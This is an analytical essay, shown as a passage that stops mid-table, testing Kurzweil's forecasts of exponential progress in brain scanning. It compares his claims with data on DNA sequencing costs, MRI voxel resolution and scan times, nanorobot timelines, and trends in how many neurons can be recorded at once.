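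*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that the finding of falling research productivity is disputed. Some critics object to the measurements, and others argue that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce. The finding also depends heavily on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define it as a fixed percentage improvement, and they concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. That is the right question for judging an exponential forecast. They also assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. Allowing for duplicated work makes the decline smaller, but the decline would remain even if the growth in effort were halved.

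The feedback could become stronger if computers did more of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds this second loop to the equation for AI software. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The combined strength of the two loops plays the role of φ. If it is above 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or hardware.

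Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for the loop in which AI speeds up AI research to sustain itself, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9% and rising. By these estimates, the loop was not self-sustaining in September 2026, though it may become so. Shortages of data, human judgement or computing power for experiments could weaken it again. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI may get better at AI research without improving as much at other work. Brain scanning research depends heavily on instruments and tissue, so it could gain much less than software research.

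### What drove chips, and how much of it brain scanning shares

With most products, engineers have to trade one quality against another, but for several decades smaller transistors were cheaper, faster and used less power. Chipmakers could therefore improve nearly everything customers cared about by printing finer patterns on silicon.

Sales to a mass market paid for that work. The same manufacturing methods produced chips for calculators, cars, telephones and data centres, so each improvement brought in revenue from many industries. Bloom and colleagues suggest that this broad demand explains why firms kept expanding their research even as each researcher achieved less. Producing chips in large volumes also gave manufacturers experience, which lowers costs under Wright's law.

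The industry's expectations mattered too. From the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps that listed what each future generation of chips would require. A company that made chip-printing equipment could start developing a machine years before anyone needed it, confident that the other parts of the process would be ready at the same time. A chip maker that fell behind could expect its rivals to stay on schedule. In this way, a forecast helps make itself true. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, described Moore's Law as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil quoted this view to argue that the trend had a deeper cause.

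Kurzweil has a point, since the builders of relay and vacuum-tube computers had no roadmap to follow. However, Nordhaus found no steady improvement in computing before 1945. The industry's failed projection of clock speeds also showed that expecting a trend to continue is not always enough to sustain it.

Brain scanning has few of the conditions that sustained Moore's Law. A smaller voxel in a living brain gives off less signal, so a finer image usually takes longer to scan or requires a stronger magnet. In preserved tissue, halving the width of a voxel multiplies the number of voxels, and the amount of data to collect and store, by eight. Hospitals buy many MRI scanners, but they use them for diagnosis, and a quicker or more reliable scanner may be more useful to them than one that resolves single neurons. The microscopes that map brain wiring sell mainly to research laboratories. The *Whole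 Brain Emulation Roadmap* of 2008 examines what emulation would require, but it does not commit suppliers to a delivery schedule.

Brain scanning does benefit from cheaper computing, as chips do, and Kurzweil considered computing the main element in higher-resolution imaging. How much it helps depends on how much of the cost is computing. A commenter on *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* connected this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that speeding up one part of a job can save no more than that part's share of the total. If computing makes up half the cost of a brain scan, free computing would halve the cost once, and any further reduction would have to come from spending less on magnets, microscopes, tissue preparation and people.

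### DNA sequencing as the strongest case beyond computing

If the law of accelerating returns holds anywhere outside electronics, it should hold for DNA sequencing. The halving times in the table are calculated from the US National Human Genome Research Institute's cost figures.

| Period | Cost per genome | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to about $7 million | about 1.6 years |
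| October 2007 to the end of 2015 | about $7 million to under $1,500 | about 8 months |
| End of 2015 to 2022 | under $1,500 to about $500 | 4 years or more |

Over the whole period, the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 190,000-fold, halving about every 1.2 years. That is faster than the number of transistors on a chip has doubled, and close to the pace Kurzweil reported for computing. Ultima Genomics' $60 genome would mean the cost has halved about every 1.4 years since 2022, though that price and the 2022 figure may not cover the same expenses.

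The steep fall in DNA sequencing costs began when laboratories changed methods. The older machines separated DNA fragments in narrow tubes and read a limited number at a time. The new ones fixed millions of fragments to a surface and photographed them together as chemical reactions revealed each letter. This fits Kurzweil's account of a new paradigm replacing an old one, but his theory did not predict the date or size of the jump, or the slow years that followed. One supplier, Illumina, dominated the market in those years, and weak competition may have kept prices up.

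Some of the causes of progress in chips also applied to DNA sequencing. Packing more DNA fragments onto the same surface cut the cost of sequencing each one, much as packing more transistors onto a chip cut the cost of each transistor. From 2004 the National Human Genome Research Institute also funded work towards a $1,000 genome, which gave competing teams a common target. Piecing the fragments together required cheap computing.

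Kurzweil's own example, the Human Genome Project, is about output instead of cost. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes him recalling that by 1990 scientists had taken a year to sequence one ten-thousandth of the genome. If their yearly output doubled every year from then on, the total would reach a whole genome after about 13 years, and the project did finish in 2003. This is a fair reason not to extend early progress in a straight line. But output, like the amount of data in GenBank, also rises with spending, so it is weaker evidence than the cost per genome.

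DNA sequencing shows that a measuring technology outside electronics can improve as quickly as computing, but it did so through a kind of parallel reading that brain mappers can only partly imitate. A laboratory can copy DNA millions of times before reading it, and can read the fragments in any order because software matches their overlapping ends. Nobody can copy a piece of brain tissue, and a map of the brain's wiring has to preserve where each piece was. A damaged or missing slice can cut thousands of connections.

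### How fast most technologies improve

DNA sequencing and computing are famous for improving quickly, so they are poor guides to a technology whose pace is unknown. A better starting point is the base rate, or how often technologies in general improve that quickly. The engineer Christopher Magee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have estimated it from patents. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) recounts that Benson and Magee first gathered performance records for 28 technologies, using 71 measures. They found that the citations and dates of a technology's patents predicted its rate of improvement fairly well (R² = 0.76).

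*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) extends patent-based estimates to 1,757 technologies, which cover 97% of the US patent system. More than 60% of them improve by less than 12.5% a year, and about 83% by less than 25%. At 12.5% a year, performance doubles about every six years and becomes roughly 10 times better in twenty. At 25%, it doubles about every three years and becomes nearly 90 times better in twenty. Kurzweil described the resolution of brain scanning as doubling every year, which would make it a million times better over the same period.

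These rates are predictions from patents, so any one of them could be far from the true rate. The overall distribution is more trustworthy because it resembles the one Farmer and Lafond found in the actual costs of 53 technologies. A forecaster should therefore start with a doubling time of several years for a scanner with no track record, and shorten it only with direct evidence of faster improvement.

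### Where progress became more expensive

In some fields, costs have risen instead. The best-known example is drug discovery, where the trend is called "Eroom's law", Moore's name spelled backwards. Jack Scannell and colleagues introduced the term in 2012, after finding that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Bloom and colleagues report a slower decline of 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015, which halves research productivity every 20 years. They measure effort by the number of researchers the money could have hired, which grew more slowly than inflation-adjusted spending because wages rose faster than prices.

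The tools of drug discovery improved enormously over the same decades. Chemists could test more compounds, biologists could read genomes and everyone had faster computers, yet each new drug cost more. Results in cancer medicine were similar for part of that time. Bloom and colleagues calculated how many years of life each published clinical trial saved per 100,000 people, and the figure fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006, after rising in the previous decade. A field's instruments can therefore improve exponentially without its results doing the same, so exponentially better brain scanning might not lead to exponential progress in understanding or emulating brains.

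Nuclear power did even worse, with its cost doubling roughly every five years at the rate in Farmer and Lafond's data. Builders assemble plants on site, in small numbers and over many years, so they get little of the repetition that lowers costs in a factory. Safety requirements have also grown. The most specialised scientific instruments are also built in small numbers, though they don't face the same regulation.

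### The charge of cherry-picking

*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* accuses Kurzweil of choosing examples that suit his law and leaving out the many technologies that violate it. Commenters on the review suggested examples of such technologies, including nuclear power, drug discovery, construction and transport. One pointed out that the speed record for crewed aircraft dates from 1976. Others defended these technologies, and one replied that satellites had replaced the fast spy planes and that cars had become much safer, if not much faster.

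That exchange points to a second kind of selection, since an analyst who keeps looking can usually find some measure that has improved. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, are unusually open about this. To find out whether space exploration follows Moore's Law, they looked for a simple measure that "shows a useful trend". They rejected the launch weight of spacecraft because it had hardly changed, and chose how long spacecraft last. Lifespan doubled every seven years over the whole record but improved little after the 1990s, and the doubling time for NASA's missions since then is 17 years. Their search is reasonable for exploring a subject, but the trend it found is weak evidence of a general law, because they would have kept looking if lifespan had not risen.

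Kurzweil answered such counterexamples in his reply to Modis by saying that his law covers the price-performance and capacity of information technologies, which excludes aircraft and power stations. This is narrower than the claim in his 2001 essay that the law "applies to all of technology" and is merely easiest to measure in information technologies. The narrower version also requires a definition of information technology that does not depend on how fast something improves. Kurzweil has applied the law to solar power, and one commenter objected that he did so by plotting total installed capacity instead of the energy a dollar buys. Another replied that the energy per dollar had doubled about every ten years for several decades, which is exponential growth, but slow.

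Kurzweil can reasonably count a brain scanner as an information technology because it produces information. But telescopes and X-ray machines also produce information, and that does not by itself give a device the economics of a chip. A fair test would be to list all measuring instruments before looking at their records, then count how many improve at anything like the claimed rate.

### Aaronson's doubts

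In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees with Kurzweil that overcoming disease and death would be good and that no known physical law rules out uploading a brain. But he doubts Kurzweil's smooth curves, which treat setbacks as occasional interruptions to steady progress. Aaronson instead sees "a few fragile and improbable victories" that war or environmental collapse could undo. He adds that progress in transport and energy seems to have slowed.

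One answer to the point about fragility comes from Kurzweil's 2005 book, where he argues that recessions, even the Great Depression, were weak cycles on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been. Evidence from technology costs does not support the same confidence, because the random-walk model that matched Farmer and Lafond's data treats each shock as permanent.

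Aaronson's other main reason is that easier questions come first. Researchers in his field can often state a problem perfectly but have no idea how to solve it, and they learn not to guess how long it will take. He also thinks that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way why it was the wrong goal. When pressed for a guess, he put human-level AI many centuries or even millennia away, but allowed for surprises.

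That guess now looks wrong, since economists are estimating how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned of the mistake in a comment on the post, arguing that not knowing how to build something is different from knowing that it is far away. But the same argument weakens Kurzweil's dates, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, because Moore's Law cannot predict when a research breakthrough will come. AI's recent progress has come from training large neural networks, which Kurzweil had listed as a separate route from copying the brain, so it is little evidence that the scanning half of his forecast is on schedule.

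### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made the most direct case against the exponential claims about brain scanning in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain scientifically, duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch. A detailed understanding by 2045 would, they argued, take a massive acceleration of neuroscience.

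Allen and Greaves expected progress in neuroscience to slow because of what they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the human brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", since closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons. In the general feedback equation, this amounts to claiming that φ for neuroscience is below 1 and perhaps below zero. Progress could still be exponential under such a brake, but research effort would have to grow exponentially too, and faster than it did for chips if returns diminish more quickly.

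They did not think duplicating the brain would avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relates their example of a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy because the diagram does not show how the parts work together. A wiring map of a brain likewise records only structure. To emulate the brain, researchers also need to know how strongly each connection acts, how each type of neuron responds, and how both change over time.

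In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read his 2005 book, which contains a substantial argument against the complexity brake. Kurzweil estimates there that the compressed human genome holds 30 to 100 million bytes, less than the program file of Microsoft Word. He argues that the brain's basic design cannot be more complicated than the genome, because the genome contains the instructions for growing a brain. He puts the information in an adult brain at about 10^18 bits, roughly a billion times as much as in the genome. Most of the detail that daunted Allen and Greaves would then come from repetition, chance and learning, and a scientist would not have to understand each neuron separately.

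This is a good reason to think that the principles are finite and that researchers could eventually write them down. It is a much weaker reason to think they will do so soon, because the genome works only through the chemistry of living cells. Biologists have had the human sequence since 2003, but they still have to work out how cells turn it into a brain. The argument also helps only with the first of Kurzweil's two uses for a scan, learning how brains work in general. To re-create a particular person's brain, researchers would need a billion times more detail than the genome contains, and they could get it only by measuring that brain.

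## Checking the claim about scanners for living brains

To measure a person's brain without killing them, researchers need a scanner that works on living tissue. Kurzweil expected such scanners to improve very quickly. In his 2005 book, he wrote that the resolution of noninvasive scanners, which work from outside the skull, "is doubling about every twelve months (per unit volume)".

The words in brackets greatly weaken the claim. They mean that the number of voxels in a given piece of tissue doubles each year, so each voxel has half the volume it had the year before. Because a voxel is three-dimensional, its width shrinks only by a factor of 1.26 a year (the cube root of two) and takes three years to halve. Radiologists usually give a scanner's resolution as a width, such as 1 mm, so someone who overlooked the words in brackets would expect voxels to shrink to an eighth of their width in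 three years instead of half.

Even so, the claim is bold. Suppose a scanner had voxels 1 mm wide in 2005. Twenty-one doublings by 2026 would make them about two million times smaller in volume and 128 times narrower, or about 8 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, roughly the width of a red blood cell. A scanner this fine could pick out the cell bodies of single neurons, but not the thinnest fibres or the synapses. The same calculation gives a width of 0.125 mm for 2014, the year for which Kurzweil said in 2006 that he could give a brain-scanning figure likely to be correct.

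### The chart behind the claim

The book illustrates the claim with a chart on page 159. The chart shows resolution as a width in millimetres, while the claim is about volume. The chart matches the claim only if its line falls about tenfold per decade. If resolution in millimetres doubled every year, the line would fall about a thousandfold per decade.

The chart's source list, *Resolution of Noninvasive Brain Scanning*, has three entries. The first is a 1990 book by the economist Manuel Trajtenberg about CT scanners, which build up an image from X-rays taken at many angles. The second is Michael Friebe, chief executive of a company called Neuromed, with no publication listed. The third is a 2000 paper by Robitaille, Abduljalil and Kangarlu about images of the human head from an MRI scanner with a magnetic field of 8 tesla. Most hospital MRI scanners use 1.5 or 3 tesla. The chart therefore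 combines X-ray machines that hospitals bought and a magnet that was among the strongest ever used on people.

Joining different types of scanner in this way can make progress look much faster than it was. Suppose the resolution of hospital scanners improves from 1 mm to 0.5 mm in twenty years, while the best research machine reaches 0.1 mm. A line from the first hospital scanner to the research machine shows a tenfold improvement in width, which implies that resolution by volume doubled every two years. For the hospital scanners alone, it doubled about every seven years.

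MRI did not replace CT when CT reached its limits. Hospitals still use both, because CT measures how tissue absorbs X-rays and MRI measures radio signals from the hydrogen in the tissue's water. This counts against a reply Kurzweil could make, that MRI was a new paradigm, as the transistor was after the vacuum tube.

A width in millimetres may also leave out the thickness of each slice. The title of the 8-tesla paper gives the size of its images as "2K x 2K". If 2,000 points spanned a head about 20 cm wide, they would be 0.1 mm apart. If the slices were 2 mm thick, as they are in some later images of this kind, each voxel would have a volume of 0.02 mm³, twenty times that of a cube 0.1 mm wide.

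### Conflicting figures for speed

Kurzweil also gave growth rates for the speed of scanning. A 2000 article in *Business 2.0*, which mez discussed on a mailing list in *RE* (2001), reported that brain-scanning speeds were doubling every 26 months. Ridley reported in *Future to bring nanobots, expanded intelligence* that Kurzweil told a radiology conference in 2003 that image reconstruction was doubling every 18 months. Over 21 years, the first rate gives an 830-fold improvement and the second about 16,000-fold.

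Scanning speed and image reconstruction speed may be two different quantities. Scanning speed depends on how quickly the machine collects signals from the head, while reconstruction is the calculation that turns those signals into a picture. Faster chips directly speed up the calculation but do not make the head give off a stronger signal. The reconstruction figure is therefore mostly another measure of progress in computing.

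The slower rate also fits badly with the claim about resolution. If the number of voxels in a brain doubles every 12 months but the number a machine can scan per second doubles only every 26 months, whole-brain scans take longer every year. After 21 years, a scan would take about 2,500 times as long, so one that originally took ten minutes would take more than two weeks.

### The finest images of living brains

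The best published images show much slower progress. In *Highest Resolution In Vivo Human Brain MRI Using Prospective Motion Correction*, Stucht, Danishad and colleagues (2015) described their images of living brains as among the finest ever made, if not the finest. They obtained voxels of 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.6 mm with a 7-tesla scanner. The previous best they knew of, from a 9.4-tesla machine, had voxels of 0.13 × 0.13 × 0.8 mm.

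The voxels were 0.12 mm wide in two directions, close to the 0.125 mm that the claim gives for 2014, but five times as long in the third, so their volume was more than four times that of a cube 0.125 mm wide. The scan also took 51 minutes and covered only 21 thin slices. Its resolution was a record, whereas the 1 mm used as the starting point for 2005 was ordinary. If the claim started from the 8-tesla images of 2000 instead, it would give voxels far narrower than 0.01 mm by 2015.

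Scanning the whole brain at equal detail in every direction is harder. Federau and Gallichan (2016), in *Motion-Correction Enabled Ultra-High Resolution In-Vivo 7T-MRI of the Brain*, reached 0.35 mm in all three directions after 124 minutes of scanning over two sessions. Lüsebrink, Sciarra and colleagues (2017), in *T1-weighted in vivo human whole brain MRI dataset with an ultrahigh isotropic*, reached 0.25 mm after eight hours of scanning over five sessions in three months. Their only participant had already taken part in a few hundred MRI experiments and was known for keeping very still. To get good contrast between grey and white matter, the researchers had to leave out part of the data in one direction, so the true resolution in that direction was about 0.29 mm.

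The strongest magnet yet used on people is the 11.7-tesla Iseult scanner near Paris. *In vivo imaging of the human brain with the Iseult 11.7-T MRI* (Boulant, Mauconduit and colleagues, 2024) presents the scanner's first images of living brains. The highest-resolution images had voxels of 0.19 × 0.19 × 1 mm and took just over five minutes. The last column of the table compares each voxel's volume with the volume the claim implies for that year, starting from a 1 mm cube in 2005.

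| Images of living brains | Field (tesla) | Voxel (mm) | Volume (mm³) | Scan time | Volume relative to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stucht and colleagues, 2015, thin slices | 7 | 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.6 | 0.0087 | 51 min | 9 times |
| Stucht and colleagues, 2015, blood vessels in a 28 mm slab | 7 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.008 | 56.5 min | 8 times |
| Federau and Gallichan, 2016 | 7 | 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35 | 0.043 | 124 min | 90 times |
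| Lüsebrink and colleagues, 2017, whole brain | 7 | 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 | 0.016 | 8 h | 64 times |
| Boulant and colleagues, 2024, thin slices | 11.7 | 0.19 × 0.19 × 1 | 0.036 | 5 min 16 s | 19,000 times |
| Boulant and colleagues, 2024, whole brain | 11.7 | 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 | 0.17 | 13 min | 87,000 times |

The voxels of 2024 are larger than those of 2015 partly because the 2024 scans were much shorter. Boulant and colleagues also wrote that their images had enough signal for smaller voxels. Blood vessels give a strong signal, which allows even smaller voxels. *Comprehensive ultrahigh resolution whole brain in vivo MRI dataset as a human* (2021) includes images of blood vessels with voxels 0.15 mm on each side, or 0.0034 mm³. That volume is still about 220 times what the claim implies for 2021. These scans fall far short of the thousandfold improvement per decade that the claim predicts.

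Everyday practice has changed even less than the records. According to *Multiscale characterization of the human claustrum from histology to MRI* (2026), 1 mm is still the most common resolution in published studies, and 0.5 mm is the finest researchers can achieve for a whole living brain in 15 minutes or less. If the practical limit in 2005 was 1 mm, resolution by volume has risen eightfold in 21 years, doubling every seven years. That is about 10% a year, an ordinary pace in the patent-based survey of all technologies.

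Scans of dead brains should not count towards this trend, although news reports often put them beside scans of living ones. A donated brain does not move and can stay in the scanner for as long as the researchers like. AuntMinnie's *7T MRI opens door to detailed brain images* (2019) describes a donated brain scanned at a resolution of 0.1 mm on a 7-tesla machine. Even those voxels had about 16 times the volume that the claim implies for 2019.

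### Why half the width takes 64 times as long

Progress has been slow because smaller voxels are harder to measure above the noise. An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet to line up some of the hydrogen nuclei in the brain's water. A radio pulse tips them, and they give off a faint radio signal as they return to alignment. A smaller voxel contains less water, so its signal falls in proportion to its volume, while the noise from the body and the electronics does not.

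Researchers can compensate by measuring for longer and averaging. The signal adds up with each measurement, while random noise partly cancels out, so the ratio of signal to noise rises with the square root of the scan time. For a voxel of width w and a scan of length T:

signal-to-noise ratio ∝ w³ × √T

Halving the width divides the signal by eight. Restoring the original quality requires increasing √T eightfold, so the scan must last 64 times as long. The table applies this rule to a scanner that needs five minutes for a good image at 1 mm.

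| Voxel width | Scan time at equal quality |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 5 minutes |
| 0.5 mm | 5.3 hours |
| 0.25 mm | 14 days |
| 0.125 mm | 2.5 years |
| 0.0078 mm (the claim for 2026) | about 42 million years |

Lüsebrink and colleagues make the same calculation for their own data. Each voxel had 1/64 the volume of a 1 mm cube, so the scan would have needed to take 64², or 4,096, times as long. They kept it to eight hours by using a strong magnet and accepting a noisier image.

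Scanner designers get no added benefit like the one chip makers got from smaller transistors. To match Kurzweil's rate without longer scans or worse images, they would have to double their machines' sensitivity every year.

Better computing cannot fill this gap. Computers have helped MRI a great deal by designing radio pulses, correcting for movement and reconstructing images from fewer measurements, but fewer measurements mean less signal. AI programs can sharpen a coarse scan, but they infer the extra detail from what they have learned from other scans. The result may look convincing, but it doesn't show how the neurons of this particular brain are connected.

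### What stronger magnets have added

A stronger magnet is the most direct way to get more signal, because the signal-to-noise ratio rises slightly faster than the field strength. Boulant and colleagues compared images at three field strengths, each taken in 4 minutes 17 seconds with slices 1 mm thick. They chose the voxel size at each field strength so that the contrast was similarly clear in all three images.

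| Field (tesla) | Width within the slice (mm) | Voxel volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.325 | 0.11 |
| 11.7 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Going from 3 to 11.7 tesla made the voxels about six times smaller. At Kurzweil's rate, that improvement would take a little over two and a half years.

Building the magnet took far longer. The French Atomic Energy Commission launched the project in 2001. *Commissioning of the Iseult CEA 11.7 T whole-body MRI* describes five years of research and prototypes followed by seven years of manufacturing, and the magnet first reached full strength in July 2019. The first living volunteers entered it in 2023. It weighs 132 tons and contains 182 km of superconducting wire, and 7,000 litres of liquid helium keep the wire within two degrees of absolute zero. Nobody can improve such a machine every year or two and sell it to a mass market, as Intel could with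 its processors.

Field strength has grown slowly. According to *(Ultra-) High Field Imaging*, an 8-tesla scanner was installed in Ohio in 1998, so the strongest field used on people rose by only 46% in the next 25 years. But stronger magnets have become more common. *Germany's journey toward 14 Tesla human magnetic resonance* reports more than 100 scanners at 7 tesla in 2023 and describes plans for a 14-tesla machine, which would raise the strongest field by another 20%.

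### Head movement and safety

A living head is never completely still. Lüsebrink and colleagues measured shifts of about 0.15 mm with each heartbeat and 0.35 mm with each breath. With voxels 8 micrometres wide, a heartbeat would move the brain by about 19 voxels and a breath by about 45. Stucht and colleagues call such involuntary movement a "biological resolution limit" because a stronger magnet does not remove it.

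Both teams partly corrected for movement with a camera inside the scanner. Each volunteer wore a custom-made mouthpiece, fitted to the upper teeth, with a small patterned marker on it. The camera tracked the marker 60 to 80 times a second, and the scanner continually adjusted the position of its image to follow the head. The system can detect movements of about 10 micrometres. That is precise enough for voxels of 0.25 mm, but 10 micrometres is wider than a whole voxel at the resolution Kurzweil's claim implies for 2026. Because the system treats the skull and brain as one solid object, it also cannot correct for the pulsing of blood vessels inside the brain.

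Long scans bring other problems. The brain's shape changes slightly with the time of day and with how much water a person has drunk, so Lüsebrink and colleagues could not simply add up their eight images. Matching and averaging them took a computer about four weeks. Boulant and colleagues did not yet have a system to correct for movement at 11.7 tesla, and movement spoiled about two-thirds of their high-resolution scans.

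Safety limits what researchers can do to make up for these losses. The radio pulses heat the tissue, and the heating increases with field strength. At 11.7 tesla, the radio waves are also short enough to produce bright and dark patches in the image. Boulant and colleagues dealt with both problems by sending carefully calculated pulses through several transmitters at once. Switching the scanner's weaker magnetic fields faster speeds up imaging but can stimulate a person's nerves.

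Boulant and colleagues also had to check whether the new field caused harm before they could use it routinely. They scanned 20 volunteers for 90 minutes each and put another 20 through the same procedure with the magnet secretly switched off and a hidden loudspeaker playing the noise of a scan. Tests of balance, attention and blood pressure showed no significant difference between the groups, and blood samples from the scanned volunteers showed no significant damage to their chromosomes. This is reassuring, but 20 healthy people aged 18 to 40 are too few to reveal a rare effect.

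### Why fMRI cannot show neurons firing

All the images so far show anatomy. To learn what a brain does, researchers use functional MRI (fMRI), which takes a rapid series of coarser images. When neurons in a region become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there, which usually changes the MRI signal by a few per cent. fMRI detects this change, not the neurons' electrical signals. The change in blood flow takes seconds, while a neuron fires in about a thousandth of a second. Smaller voxels would show more precisely where the blood goes, but would still not record individual neurons firing.

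In the 2005 book, Kurzweil gave the resolution of fMRI as one to three millimetres. *Human fMRI at 11.7T* (Obriot, Amor and colleagues, September 2026) reports the first whole-brain fMRI on the Iseult scanner, with voxels 1.2 mm wide and a new image every 2.12 seconds. A voxel of that size holds tens of thousands of neurons. Its width is within the range Kurzweil gave 21 years earlier, although the scanner's stronger magnetic field makes the signal clearer.

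Even this result took considerable work. When the Iseult team first tried fMRI on two volunteers, it could not find the default mode network, a group of regions whose activity rises and falls together when a person rests. One cause was vibration from switching the scanner's weaker magnetic fields, which disturbs the main field more in scanners with stronger main fields. Obriot and colleagues changed the timing and shape of the switching, corrected for head movement, and then found the network in new volunteers.

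They also found that most of the remaining noise came from the body, for example from breathing and the pulse. This noise grows with the signal, so more signal per voxel brings little benefit. This leaves some room for smaller voxels, and Obriot and colleagues tested widths of 1.0 and 0.8 mm, although the 0.8 mm setting did not cover the whole brain.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) conclude in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that neither fMRI nor EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, is detailed enough for brain emulation. In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) likewise called fMRI images "fuzzy" and said that they were not enough to reverse-engineer anything. He put his hopes in newer methods that could show single connections at work.

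He had already told the radiologists in 2003 that a new generation of tools would show individual signals in the brain within two or three years. His example was a camera from the University of Pennsylvania. According to the 2005 book, early versions could follow about a hundred cells, no more than 10 micrometres away, and only after researchers had exposed the surface of an animal's brain and stained the tissue. The method was a real advance, but it was invasive, so its progress, like that of electrodes and electron microscopes, doesn't show how fast scanners outside the skull improve.

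### Robots in the bloodstream

Kurzweil relied on outside scanners but also wanted to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. The robots would scan the neurons from close by and send the data to one another and to outside computers over a wireless network.

A sensor beside a neuron has a physical advantage because it does not have to detect the neuron's faint signal from outside the skull. Kurzweil says almost every neuron lies within two or three cell widths of a capillary, so a robot in the capillary would need to reach only about 50 micrometres.

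The main obstacle Kurzweil discussed is the blood-brain barrier, a layer of tightly packed cells that lines the brain's capillaries and keeps most substances out of the brain. To pass through it, a robot would have to be no more than about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, which leaves little room for machinery. Kurzweil suggested that a larger robot could stay in the blood and push a very thin arm through the barrier, or image the neurons through the capillary wall. Another proposal was that the robot could break through the barrier and repair the hole behind it.

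Kurzweil expected the technology to be ready in the 2020s and called this a conservative estimate. In a 2007 talk, he said that quite sophisticated robots would be working inside people's bodies and brains by 2029. He based the date on two trends: a billionfold improvement in computing over 25 years and a hundredfold reduction in the volume of technology per decade.

The second trend is much too slow to shrink the devices doctors were then using to the size of a blood cell within 25 years. Kurzweil said doctors were already putting devices the size of a pea or a BB pellet into people. A BB is about 4.4 mm wide. If a device's volume shrinks by a factor of 100 per decade, it shrinks by a factor of 100,000 in 25 years, but the device becomes only 46 times narrower. The BB-sized device would then be about 0.1 mm wide, more than ten times the width of a blood cell. It would not reach a blood cell's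 width of 8 micrometres until the late 2040s.

Kurzweil also started from the claim that devices the size of blood cells already worked in animals. His main example had cured diabetes in rats by releasing insulin at a controlled rate and keeping antibodies out. A second device could attach to a cancer cell and release a poison, but so far only in a laboratory dish. Neither device had to reach a chosen neuron, record from it and transmit the result. A trend in size cannot be used to predict when engineers will add those abilities, which also require a power source.

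Zanichelli and colleagues review EEG, fMRI, ultrasound, electrodes and optical methods for recording brain activity, but they include no chapter on nanorobots. As of late 2026, nobody has scanned even an animal's brain with robots travelling through its capillaries, and three years of the 2020s remain.

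## Checking trends in neuron recording and brain wiring maps

A finer scanner would supply only part of what an emulation needs. To reproduce a brain's internal processes, researchers must know what its neurons do and how they connect, and no scanner outside the skull shows either for single neurons. Two more relevant measures are the number of neurons researchers can record at once in a living brain and the cost of mapping one neuron and its connections in a preserved brain.

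Neuron recording and brain wiring maps have both improved greatly since the 1980s, and forecasters have drawn exponential trends for both. Decades of published experiments support the recording trend, but the trend in the cost of wiring maps is based on three projects, each on a different animal.

### The doubling time for recordings

Researchers have to open the skull to record single neurons in a mammal. They can insert thin probes into the brain, with electrodes that detect each electrical pulse to within a thousandth of a second, or they can genetically alter neurons to light up when active and film them through a microscope. Calcium imaging, the most common optical method, covers far more neurons than electrodes do but usually takes only 1 to 30 images a second.

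In a 2011 article, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed published electrode recordings and found that the number of neurons recorded at once had grown exponentially for decades, doubling every 7.4 years (Musacchio, 2026, *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*). Stevenson later shortened his estimate of the doubling time to about six years. He still keeps a public list of such recordings since about 1950, the Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*.

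In 2021, the neuroscience blog xcorr argued that even a six-year doubling time was too long because progress was speeding up. A steady exponential fitted to electrode data gave 4.5 years. A double exponential fitted the data better and put the current doubling time at 3.6 years, with a 95% range of 3.5 to 3.7. When Stevenson repeated the analysis with slightly different models, he got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

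Part of the difference comes from the statistics. The blog used Poisson regression, which assumes that a count varies by about its square root, so an experiment with 1,000 neurons should fall within about 30 of the curve. Real experiments vary far more because laboratories use different probes in different animals. The largest and most recent recordings therefore dominate the fit, and the margin of error is much too narrow. The upward bend is also a weak basis for a forecast, since Kurzweil's computing curve bent the same way until 2000 and hardware then fell behind it.

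A doubling time of around four to six years is still plausible. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, estimated the improvement for all methods at about 100-fold in 25 years, which is a doubling every 3.8 years.

### From a million neurons to 86 billion

The largest recordings cover about one million neurons in a mouse's cortex, the outer layer of the brain. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so recording all of them would take about six more doublings. A human brain has about 86 billion, or 86,000 times the current record, so recording all of those would take about 16.4 doublings.

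| Estimate | Doubling time (years) | Years to a whole mouse brain | Years to a whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 | 45 | 121 |
| Stevenson's update | 6 | 37 | 98 |
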